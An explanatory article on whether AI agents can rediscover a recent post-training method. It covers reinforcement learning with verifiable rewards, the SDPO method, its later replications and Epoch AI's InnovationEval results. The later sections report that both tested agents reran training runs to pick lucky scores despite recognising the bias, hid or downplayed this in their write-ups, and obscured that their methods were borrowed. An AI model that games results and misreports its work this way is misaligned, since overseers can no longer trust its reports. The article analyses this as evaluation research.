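# Can AI Agents Reinvent a Recent Post-Training Method? Benchmarks and Results

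## Post-training, research agents and what a rediscovery test measures

A rediscovery test evaluates whether an AI system can do original research. The evaluators pick a problem that human researchers have recently solved, withhold the solution, and give the system computing time and a way to score its attempts. They then compare the system's improvement with the one the humans found. The problem usually comes from machine learning, where an experiment runs entirely on a computer and produces a numerical score. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published one such test, InnovationEval, in which AI agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a language model post-training method that had appeared that January.

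### Post-training

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text until it is good at predicting the next word. The resulting base model is awkward to use. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with four more quiz questions, since such text tends to continue that way. Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. *Teaching AI to Improve AI*, from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, summarizes post-training as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data curation. In fine-tuning, the simplest of these, developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict the answers.

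*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this stage. In one of its tasks, an agent receives Qwen3-4B, a small base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and has to make it better at the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Fine-tuning on worked solutions would help, but somebody has to write them. Checking answers is easier, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a few lines of code can mark it.

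Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems whose answers can be checked automatically. For a math problem, the model writes several attempts, say eight, with some randomness so that they differ. A checker compares each final number with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the attempts with a reward of 1 slightly more probable and the others slightly less. It repeats this for thousands of problems. For programming tasks, the checker instead runs the model's code against a set of tests.

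In symbols, write x for a problem, y for an attempt, r(x, y) for the reward and π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces y when it sees x. Training tries to raise the average of r over problems and attempts. The basic update moves the weights in the direction

(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

averaged over many attempts. The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which y becomes more likely. The bracket sets how hard to push and which way, with b as a reference score that separates better-than-usual attempts from worse ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the existing method that SDPO competes with, takes its reference from the other attempts at the same problem.

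A reward of 0 at the end of a thousand-word solution gives a model little information to learn from. The mistake may be in one line, but the update makes the whole solution less likely. Much post-training research, including SDPO, is aimed at getting more information from each attempt than that single number provides.

### What a research agent does all day

An agent is a language model in a loop with a computer. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, some form of memory and the standing instructions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to the scaffold among the reasons why results from different set-ups are hard to compare. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis,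 Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of its experiments with a different model in its developer's own scaffold, to check whether the first scaffold explained the agents' failures, and the second run went much like the first.

The company Prime Intellect says it gives a research agent only a repository (the folder with the training code), a rulebook that defines which parts the agent may edit and what counts as a record, a machine with eight graphics processors, and one message. The message contains a target for the model's prediction error, an instruction to reach it in as few training steps as possible, and the words "never stop, never ask for input". A sandbox restricts the agent to its own working directory and a read-only copy of the data.

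From there, the agent works roughly as a person would. It reads the code and forms a guess, for instance that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) drops too early in the run. It edits a few lines, launches a training run, and compares the curves of error against training steps for the old and new versions. If the error shoots upwards, the change was bad or the code has a bug, and the agent has to work out which. If the new curve is only slightly below the old one, the difference may be luck, and a careful researcher would run both versions again from other random starting points before believing it. Keeping the learning rate high for longer was one of the changes that helped in Prime Intellect's runs.

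The length of a run limits how many such rounds fit into a day. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents searched the literature, proposed a post-training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and tried again. At that pace, one processor can complete at most about 48 runs a day. Models as large as those companies sell take far longer to train, which is one reason tests of research agents use small models.

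### The logic of the test

Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A method that appeared after that date is new to the model even though people know it. Rediscovery tests live in this gap. The evaluators take over the problem as the human researchers had it, with the same starting model, the same data and the same way of scoring. They also supply the baseline, the existing method that the humans set out to beat. They remove the new method and any mention of it. The agent gets a budget in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) and instructions to beat the baseline by a method of its own. When it has finished, the evaluators compute its share of the gain:

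share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (target method's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scores 50, the human method 60 and the agent's method 53, the agent's share of the human gain is 30%. An agent that finds no improvement scores zero, and one that beats the human method scores above 100%. Dividing by the human gain puts the result in context, since three points may be the largest gain anyone has found on one problem and negligible on another. But it also magnifies noise when the human gain is small. One point gained by chance adds 10 percentage points to the agent's share if the human gain is ten points, and 50 if it is two.

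"Rediscovery" is a slightly loose word for this, because a quite different method with the same gain would pass. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of InnovationEval, describes the goal as an innovation that is new to the model and matches the improvement in the human paper.

Comparing an agent with a published method sets a harsher standard than it seems to, because papers mostly report ideas that worked and nobody counts the researchers who spent the same months on the same problem without success. An agent that falls short of the target method may still have done as well as a typical researcher would have in one try. The agent also has a large advantage over a human researcher, because someone else has already chosen a problem where an improvement is known to exist and decided how to score the results.

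A rediscovery test fails if the agent can look up the method or already knows it. An agent might find the method through web search or in the code it receives, so evaluators cut off internet access and clean the files. Knowledge from training is harder to deal with, because nobody can remove a paper from a finished model. After Owen and Bye built their task, but before they finished their write-up, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, and those models showed signs of knowing its details. A rediscovery test built on one paper therefore stays valid only until about the next round of model releases. Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their questions from papers that were not yet public, which meant they could even give agents access to the open web. However, each test of this kind needs researchers who are willing to share unpublished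 work.

### Two tasks that resemble it

A reproduction test would give the agent the SDPO paper and ask for working code that reaches the published numbers. This is hard because papers leave out details and training code can fail without obvious errors, but the paper supplies the idea. CORE-Bench, one of the older benchmarks that Kirgis and colleagues survey, is a reproduction test in which the agent works from the code and data of published studies. Full marks on such a task are evidence of careful reading and good engineering, but they are not evidence that the agent could have thought of the method.

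In free optimization, the evaluators hide nothing and ask the agent to raise a named score by any means within the rules. *PostTrainBench*, by Rank and colleagues, is an example. It gives the agent ten hours on one graphics processor and prescribes no strategy. An agent can raise its score a lot with well-known methods: find a good public data set, fine-tune on it, adjust the settings and keep the best version. Companies pay people to do this, so the skill is worth measuring. But an agent can score high without a new idea, and the score alone doesn't show whether it had one.

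A rediscovery test is designed to close off both routes. The agent doesn't have the paper, so it cannot follow it. The baseline is already a strong, well-tuned version of what people knew, so routine adjustment should add only a little, and any large gain should come mostly from a better method. But if the evaluators have tuned the baseline badly, an agent can get part of the gain by tuning it properly, and the test becomes free optimization again.

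Reproduction also helps explain failures at rediscovery. An agent that fails without the paper may have lacked the idea, or may have had a good idea and implemented it badly. Running the agent again with the paper, as Owen and Bye did, helps distinguish the two.

### What experts wanted evaluations to measure

Automated AI research could speed up AI progress, because each generation of systems would help to build the next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop about this prospect that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants worried in particular that people would understand and control less of the research as machines did more of it, and that everyone outside the companies would have less time to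 react to the results. They broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration is possible, but disagreed about how likely it is.

The participants disagreed partly about what happens to the work that machines cannot yet do. Some expected AI to take over research tasks one by one until no bottleneck remained. Others expected the remaining human tasks to limit the speed of research. The report ties this second view to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, if a fraction p of a job becomes instantaneous, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). If AI completely automated 60% of a researcher's hours, the researcher would work two and a half times as fast, however good the coding agent was. Any further speedup would require automating some of the other 40%.

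The 60% is one researcher's own estimate. David Owen, who co-wrote the InnovationEval summary, had collected it two years earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), which is based on hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers. Their descriptions of their work bear directly on rediscovery tests. They said that forming hypotheses took little time but determined whether a project was valuable, while coding and debugging took up most of their time. All eight expected automation over the following five years to come in implementation, not in ideas or the interpretation of results.

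Owen also showed them two evaluation tasks that were still in development. In one, an agent had to replace a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another) with a variant that needs less compute, retrain the model and report how well it performed. In the other, the agent had to find a timing bug in code for graphics processors. Six of the eight thought agents that could do such tasks would automate a significant part of AI research. A sceptic said the first task was worth "hours or days in a multi-month project".

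Their requests for better evaluations now look like a partial description of a rediscovery test. One researcher wanted open-ended tasks in which the code already works and the agent has to choose its own change to raise the score. Others asked for unfamiliar codebases and problems from outside the training data, since an agent might remember the solution to a familiar one. Two wanted evaluators to look at reliability, for example by grading the average attempt as well as the best. They asked for this because when an agent tries out an architecture and reports that it failed, the researcher doesn't know whether the architecture is bad or the agent made a mistake. Five of the eight would have preferred a study of how much faster researchers work with AI tools, which a rediscovery test doesn't measure.

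In their CSET workshop report, Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and then ideation, to strategy and leadership at the top. Several benchmarks existed for engineering and a few for conducting experiments, but as of January 2026 they knew of none for ideation or strategy. They suggested that an ideation benchmark could measure whether an AI system can find ways to improve another model on some metric. A rediscovery test does this and adds a human result for comparison. It doesn't test strategy, because the evaluators have already decided what is worth working on.

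Coding benchmarks cannot fill the gap. Chan and colleagues found in March 2026 that existing evaluations still mainly covered software engineering and had little on generating research ideas or choosing among them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for a detailed catalogue of AI researchers' tasks, warns against extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that most benchmarks of AI research report no human baseline, or only what people managed in 8 or 40 hours. A published method is a much stronger baseline than these short attempts.

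METR's other criticism, that agents may do well on textbook or toy problems and still have nothing to contribute to the highly optimized algorithms at the frontier, is harder to address. One of the researchers Owen interviewed had similarly said that some new training methods worked on large models but had never worked on small ones. An agent with a small model and a fixed budget of GPU-hours has no way to find those methods.

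## The human method to be matched: Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced SDPO as a change to only the quantity in GRPO that determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each part of an answer.

### What GRPO does with a wrong answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a group of G answers to the same question, GRPO gives answer i the advantage

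A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

This is the term (r − b) in the basic reinforcement learning update, with the group's average reward as b. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Hübotter and colleagues leave that step out because it biases training.

Suppose the model writes four programs for one problem, and only the first passes its tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their average is 0.25, so the first program gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25. Every token in a failed program gets the same −0.25, even if forty lines are correct and only one divides by zero. This error partly averages out over many samples, since correct lines also appear in programs that pass, but generating those samples takes computing time.

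If all four programs fail, or all four pass, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is common. When Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, more than half of the batches had no variation in reward within 100 steps.

But the software that returns the 0 usually also returns an error message, which GRPO doesn't use. In one example from the SDPO paper, the message reports a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it.

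### How SDPO uses the feedback

SDPO also begins by sampling a group of answers, eight per question in the main experiments, and checking them. It then builds a second prompt for each answer. This prompt repeats the question and adds a successful answer from the same group or, if there is none, the error output from the failed attempt. It ends with an instruction to solve the original question correctly.

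The training software places the original answer after the new prompt, and the model computes the probability of each token in that answer given the feedback, without generating any new text. The same model therefore produces two sets of probabilities for the same answer, one without the feedback (the "student") and one with it (the "teacher").

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to return all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The two sets of probabilities then differ mainly at the few tokens where the range has to change.

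Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the loss

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[ π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) ] )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the question, f for the feedback, and y_<t for the part of the answer before position t. The dot stands for every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

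Working out the gradient of this loss gives an update of the same form as GRPO's, except that every candidate token v at every position has an advantage of its own:

A_t(v) = log [ π_θ(v | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(v | x, y_<t) ]

If a token has probability 0.2 without the feedback and 0.6 with it, its advantage is log 3, or about 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is −1.10. A token with the same probability in both cases has an advantage of zero. In the program with the division by zero, the update should therefore concentrate on the bad line and leave the forty good lines roughly as they are. The update can also raise the probability of a token that the model didn't write, which GRPO cannot do directly.

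Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from a group of four failed attempts if they come with error messages. When the only feedback is right or wrong, a group with no successes provides nothing to put in the second prompt, and SDPO has little more to learn from than GRPO does.

The "stopgrad" in the loss treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update, so training only moves the student toward the teacher. Without it, training could also close the gap by making the model ignore the feedback, because the student and teacher share weights.

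The teacher still changes from one update to the next, because the weights do, and this can make training unstable. Hübotter and colleagues slow it down by giving the teacher a running average of the student's weights:

θ_teacher ← (1 − α) θ_teacher + α θ_student

In the coding experiments, α is 0.01. With this teacher, the best accuracy in the first 90 training steps was 49.3%. A teacher frozen at the starting weights did almost as well, at 48.8%. When the teacher was not restrained in either way, the best accuracy was 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. GRPO reached 41.2% on the same task, so a researcher who tried self-distillation without restraining the teacher would have seen it score below the baseline.

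The extra computation is one more pass over text the model has already written. A graphics processor can handle all positions of a finished text at once but must generate new text token by token, so the pass adds little time unless the model is small and its answers are short. To save memory, the software compares only the 20 to 100 most likely tokens at each position. The change to existing GRPO code is also small. The paper's pseudocode for the loss takes 16 lines, including comments.

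### The published results

The main result comes from LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems from February to May 2025. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training. After 80 training steps, it solved 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO, averaged over three random seeds. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The experiments ran on a single machine with four Nvidia GH200 processors. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.8 points for GRPO and 0.6 for SDPO, so the 7.6-point gap is much larger than the variation between seeds. An agent whose method reached 45% would have achieved half of the human method's gain over GRPO.

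Hübotter and colleagues strengthened the GRPO baseline with several recent improvements, and for the science and tool-use experiments they tuned the learning rates and batch settings of both methods. To find out which part of SDPO mattered, they also averaged its advantages over each answer, so that all the answer's tokens shared one value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, though by less than full SDPO did. Part of the gain therefore comes from using the feedback at all, and an agent could achieve that part without discovering per-token credit.

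The second set of experiments covered four science subjects and tool use, where a model has to turn a request into the right call to a piece of software. These tasks gave no error messages, so SDPO used successful answers from the same group as feedback. Overall accuracy was 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached within five hours of training, using the better of two GRPO variants in each case.

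| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 57.5 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO scored lower than GRPO on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo3. After one hour, it was also behind on materials science with Qwen3, and on physics and biology with Olmo3. Chemistry accounts for most of SDPO's overall lead. Without chemistry, its average advantage over GRPO in the table is about 0.4 points, or about one point if each method gets the best settings for each task and model separately.

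SDPO's performance also depends on model size. On LiveCodeBench, its lead over GRPO was slight with the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with size, and with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to weaker models making poorer use of information in the prompt, which makes them poor teachers. A researcher who screened ideas on the smallest available model could easily have rejected SDPO.

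### How large a step it was

Most of SDPO's components had been published by 2025. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's probabilities, had been standard for a decade. In 2022, Snell and colleagues used a model as its own teacher by collecting its output with extra context in the prompt, then training it to produce the same output without that context. Agarwal and colleagues had described on-policy distillation, where the student writes the answer and a stronger teacher scores each token. This is close to the SDPO loss, except that SDPO uses the model itself as the teacher. Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, let models correct their work after reading feedback in the prompt, without changing the weights.

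The remaining steps were to put the feedback in the teacher's prompt, use the same model as teacher and student, and have the teacher re-score the original answer instead of writing a better one. The last choice matters. Hübotter and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach, in which the teacher writes new answers and the student learns to copy the successful ones, but it reached 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, barely above GRPO.

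According to their paper, Jonas Hübotter conceived the project in summer 2025 and worked on it full-time from then on. The idea of self-distillation came out of discussions in which a co-author, Lejs Behric, pointed out that distillation from a strong teacher assigns credit token by token. The team had eleven members by the end, and much of the work went into software, experiments and the choice of feedback, so the half-year to publication is a poor measure of how long the idea itself took.

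SDPO and a similar method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), appeared independently within days of each other, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the field by Robert and Qader (2026). OPSD was developed by Zhao and colleagues from UCLA, the University of Hong Kong and Meta. It gives the teacher a reference solution from the data set, whereas SDPO gives it an error message or one of the model's own successes. Both methods are motivated by the same two weaknesses of GRPO, and one version of OPSD uses the same log-ratio as SDPO for its advantage. On competition mathematics, OPSD matched GRPO while generating far fewer tokens, although Robert and Qader cite a measurement in which each OPSD training step took nearly twice as long as a GRPO step.

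*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (February 2026) presented another method called OPSD, for agents that act over many turns. It combines reinforcement learning with a penalty that keeps the student close to a better-informed copy of itself. Wentse Chen and colleagues had already applied on-policy self-distillation to simple grid worlds in a 2025 conference paper. A fifth paper, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), uses a similar method to train on expert demonstrations, but it shares two authors with the SDPO paper, so it isn't an independent discovery.

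So many near-simultaneous versions suggest that SDPO was a modest conceptual step for specialists who knew the literature of 2025. On-policy distillation had recently become popular, GRPO's weakness was well known, and replacing the compute-heavy teacher was a natural goal. An AI agent with the same literature in its training data would have had most of the ideas it needed. It would still have had to choose this combination from many plausible ones and make the teacher stable enough for the gain to show.

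### Later tests

As of August 2026, Robert and Qader count more than two hundred works in the field that OPSD opened. Several of these works rerun SDPO, with mixed results.

*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the science and tool-use experiments with the original settings but trained for longer. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO led GRPO by 64.8% to 61.8% after one hour. GRPO led by 72.5% to 71.1% after five hours, and by ten hours it had reached 74.0% while SDPO had not improved on its best score. In the original paper, SDPO still led by about 1.6 points on average at five hours with this model. Li and colleagues attribute the stall partly to training on answers that are already correct, where SDPO may push one good solution towards a different one for no benefit. Their method, which uses SDPO for failed answers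 and GRPO for the rest, reached 77.4%. Hübotter and colleagues had tried a simpler blend, a weighted sum of the two methods' advantages for every token, and found it slightly worse than plain SDPO on their stronger models.

*I-SDPO* (2026) later reported more favorable results for plain SDPO on the same family of science questions. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO scored about nine points higher than GRPO, though again lower than a hybrid of the two.

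SDPO has done worse on mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME. GRPO raised its score from 54.7 to 56.0, while SDPO with full solutions in the teacher's prompt cut it by about 40%. They trace the drop to the loss of words such as "wait" and "perhaps". On 100 problems, the model used about 180 such words per answer when it worked alone and about 9 when it could read the solution. A student that imitates the model with the solution becomes more confident and stops checking its work, but it has no solution to rely on at test time. Hübotter and colleagues had presented shorter answers, with less "Hmm" and "Wait", as a benefit of SDPO, and on their science questions they may well have been.

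Other attempts to use SDPO on mathematics had similar results. *STEPS* (2026) tested more than a dozen configurations of SDPO and a hybrid, and validation accuracy fell during training. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO's score on a base model dropped to zero within 20 steps. The least negative result is in *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), where SDPO averaged 38.83 and GRPO 39.58 across mathematics, science and general reasoning, both far above the untrained model's 30.16. The original paper didn't test most of these settings, so the later results show limits on where SDPO works more than they contradict the original findings.

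The most direct challenge to the coding result came in October 2026, when Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that the original experiment trained and tested on the same LiveCodeBench problems. Hübotter and colleagues had held back half of each problem's test cases, but no whole problems. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half, trained on one half, and tested on both.

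They reproduced SDPO's lead at 80 steps on the training problems, even with unseen test cases, but the lead disappeared on the new problems. After 200 steps, GRPO had gained 3.7 points on the new problems with Qwen3-8B, 4.9 with Qwen3-14B and 2.6 with Olmo3-7B, whereas SDPO had lost 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. SDPO also produced fewer distinct programs per training problem, which fits the suspicion that it was memorizing solutions. GRPO also overtook SDPO on the training problems after about 160 steps with both Qwen3 models, though SDPO stayed ahead there with Olmo3.

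They found a similar pattern in science. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B reached 77.7% in that domain with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO, but its average accuracy in the other four domains fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. The original paper instead found that SDPO damaged a model's other abilities slightly less than GRPO did, but it trained the model on code and tested it on general knowledge and instruction-following.

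The length of training therefore matters a great deal in a rediscovery test. SDPO is hard to match at 80 steps, but with enough extra steps an agent might match it by leaving GRPO running. The choice of test problems also matters, because if they are also the training problems, an agent that finds a better way to teach general programming skill could score below SDPO, as GRPO did.

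## Epoch AI's InnovationEval: design, budget and results without the paper

In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye gave two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem that SDPO had solved. They asked each agent for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Fable 5 found no improvement, and Sol found a small one, worth 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading and 15% on a stricter one. Both agents made their results look better than they were.

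### The task and the budget

Each agent had to come up with research ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. It started from an existing codebase, worked in a sandbox without internet access, and continued until it succeeded or gave up.

InnovationEval sets a demanding standard because it tests only for level 5 on the scale Epoch AI uses in its catalogue of research tasks. The scale rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. A model at that level could greatly help a research team and still score zero on InnovationEval.

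Weak programming is unlikely to explain a low score, at least in Sol's case. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that Sol can complete. Research & Development World reported that one version of the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even the low end is longer than a working day, though METR considered none of its numbers robust.

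METR nevertheless concluded that Sol does not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI, which had to approve METR's text before publication, made a similar assessment. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the company's new flagship model and reports that it did not reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. InnovationEval directly tests that judgment.

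Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars. That is 300 times what Rank and colleagues allow in PostTrainBench, and enough to run a machine with eight GPUs for just over two weeks. In the SDPO paper, Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use experiments took about six hours per run on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Each agent could therefore do 125 runs of that size, enough to test about 40 ideas three times each.

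An agent could test more by stopping unpromising runs early. On chemistry with Qwen3-8B, SDPO led the better of two GRPO variants by 7.3 points after one hour of training. An agent that had come up with SDPO could have noticed a gap like that using about four GPU-hours. On some other tasks, SDPO took longer to pull ahead or never did. Still, 3,000 GPU-hours looks like enough for an agent to recognize a method as good as SDPO, provided the agent thinks of one and implements it properly.

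### Scoring at equal training time

An agent's share of the gain depends on whether the evaluators compare the two methods after the same number of training steps or the same wall-clock time. Suppose a new method takes 50% longer per step than the baseline. After 100 steps it scores 45 and the baseline scores 42, an apparent gain of three points. But in the same time the baseline could have done 150 steps and might have reached 44, which would cut the gain to one point.

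Differences of this size are realistic. In the SDPO paper's chemistry experiment with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 65.9% after one hour and 74.5% after five. That 8.6-point gain is larger than SDPO's 6.4-point lead over GRPO at five hours. On biology, the same GRPO variant rose from 35.1% to 59.9%. If an evaluator ignored training time, an agent could make the baseline look weak just by inventing a slow method.

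The correction matters for Sol because its method made training significantly slower. On the generous reading, which ignores the slowdown, the method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. This fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar wall-clock times and counted only the part of the method that was in scope. Gains from repeating a run until it comes out well, for example, were out of scope.

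The time correction is fair if Sol's method was slow because it did more computation, for instance by generating more answers per question, since the baseline could also use more computation to train for longer. But new code is often slow because nobody has optimized it yet. If that caused the delay, the correction would be unfair to a prototype, since an engineer might later remove most of the delay.

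SDPO's published result on LiveCodeBench, which is not one of InnovationEval's own scores, gives an idea of what the percentages mean. SDPO beat GRPO there by 7.6 points, or about ten of the 131 problems. A 35% share of that gain would be 2.7 points, or three or four problems, and a 15% share would be 1.1 points, or one or two problems.

Owen and Bye say Sol seems to have achieved even this small gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. The task was to develop something new, so Sol's 15% is better evidence of competent engineering than of research ability.

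### Picking the best of several runs

When the agents struggled to make progress, both began to repeat nearly identical training runs to find a higher score. The model samples its answers at random during training, so two runs of the same code end with different scores. Repeating runs is normally good practice because the average of several is more reliable than any single score, but the agents didn't average theirs.

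The bias this creates is easy to calculate. Suppose a method does nothing at all, so that its true score equals the baseline's, and suppose that individual runs scatter around that score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Write Φ(z) for the probability that one run lands less than z points above the true score. All n runs stay below z with probability Φ(z)^n. The expected lead of the best run is therefore

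E[best of n] = ∫ z · n · Φ(z)^(n−1) · φ(z) dz

where φ is the bell curve itself. For two runs the integral is 1/√π, or about 0.56 points. For five it is 1.16. The table also expresses the lead as a share of a 7.6-point gain, the size of SDPO's on LiveCodeBench.

| Runs of a useless method | Expected lead of the best run | Share of a 7.6-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 points | 7% |
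| 5 | 1.16 points | 15% |
| 10 | 1.54 points | 20% |
| 40 | 2.16 points | 28% |

On these assumptions, an agent with no working idea could expect to show 15% of the human gain by running its code five times and reporting the best result. This matches Sol's corrected share only by coincidence, as Owen and Bye had already excluded gains from reruns from that figure. The noise in the SDPO paper was similar in size, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between GRPO runs on LiveCodeBench.

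The same thing can happen without any intention to mislead. If an agent tries 40 different ideas, none of which works, and runs each once, the best-scoring idea will still look about two points better than the baseline. Human researchers have this problem too. The usual remedy is to rerun the best-scoring idea and report only the new runs. On average, a useless method will then score no better than the baseline, while a real improvement will mostly remain.

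The agents had enough compute to do this. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, four runs each of the new method and the baseline would be just enough to put a true difference of 1.1 points about two standard errors above zero. At 24 GPU-hours a run, the eight runs would take 192 GPU-hours, or about 6% of the budget.

Keeping the best run makes sense only when a company wants a good model and doesn't care how it got one. It can then train five copies and release the best. Some of the best copy's lead will be luck on the test questions, but some may be real. The lead isn't evidence that the training method is better, though, because the baseline would get the same boost from the same number of attempts.

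This is also why Hübotter and colleagues can reasonably report the best score within a time limit in their science experiments. Each training run produces a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), and picking the best one inflates the score slightly. Because they do this for both SDPO and GRPO, most of the inflation should cancel out, unless one method gets extra runs to choose from.

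### What the agents reported, and what they knew

Owen and Bye found from the transcripts, which record the agents' reasoning and commands, that both agents recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and only for some of the metrics. Sol left them out of its write-up.

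Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, but say it is unclear how far the behavior reflects intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherence. This caution seems right. The remark about fishing shows that Fable 5 correctly identified the problem at one point in a very long run. It doesn't show that the agent still had the problem in mind when it wrote up the results, or that it left out the details to deceive anyone. Fable 5's partial disclosure also doesn't fit well with a deliberate plan to hide the reruns. Sol disclosed nothing, which is more suspicious, though a careless summary could also explain that.

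Owen and Bye exclude gains from selecting lucky runs from the score whether or not the agent meant to cheat, because those gains don't come from the method. Intent matters more for fixing the behavior. A clear rule, such as "report the average of all final runs", might be enough for a confused agent, but an agent that understands the rule and evades it would need better training or closer monitoring.

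The write-ups were also misleading about novelty. Both agents explained their mechanisms in detail but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. They barely acknowledged existing work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye don't accuse the agents of outright falsehoods on this point.

Omissions like these are hard to catch from the write-up alone. A reader who sees a detailed account of a new mechanism next to a higher score would naturally assume that the mechanism raised the score. To check, the reader would have to train again without the mechanism, count the runs behind the score, and know the literature well enough to recognize the borrowed parts. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of an agent's research carefully, which undercuts the value of using AI for it.

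How much the need for checking reduces the value of automated research depends on how much work the checking takes. Software could automatically rerun a claimed improvement a few times, using much less computing time than the search that led to it, and this would expose most gains from lucky runs. But judging whether a method is new, or whether the described mechanism is the part that works, takes expert attention, which automated research is supposed to save. The checking might still be worthwhile if agents succeeded often. In this test, the evaluators had to do all of it and found almost nothing.

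### Objections to the design

InnovationEval tests one kind of research on one problem. Epoch AI's catalogue divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks. Many of them hardly come up when an agent trains a small model in a sandbox, such as maintaining large computing clusters or running a model reliably for its users. Even within post-training, SDPO may be an unusual target. Owen and Bye describe the results as early and plan to expand and repeat the test.

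Epoch AI chose a fairly attainable target, since several groups had arrived at similar methods at about the same time. We would learn much less from an agent's failure to match a method that only one team in the world could have found.

Other evidence suggests that the result is not specific to SDPO. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a much broader test from the company Scale AI. About 60 AI researchers contributed 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development. The 13 models tested include successors of Fable 5 and Sol. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. Yi and Gosai conclude that AI systems cannot yet drive their own improvement.

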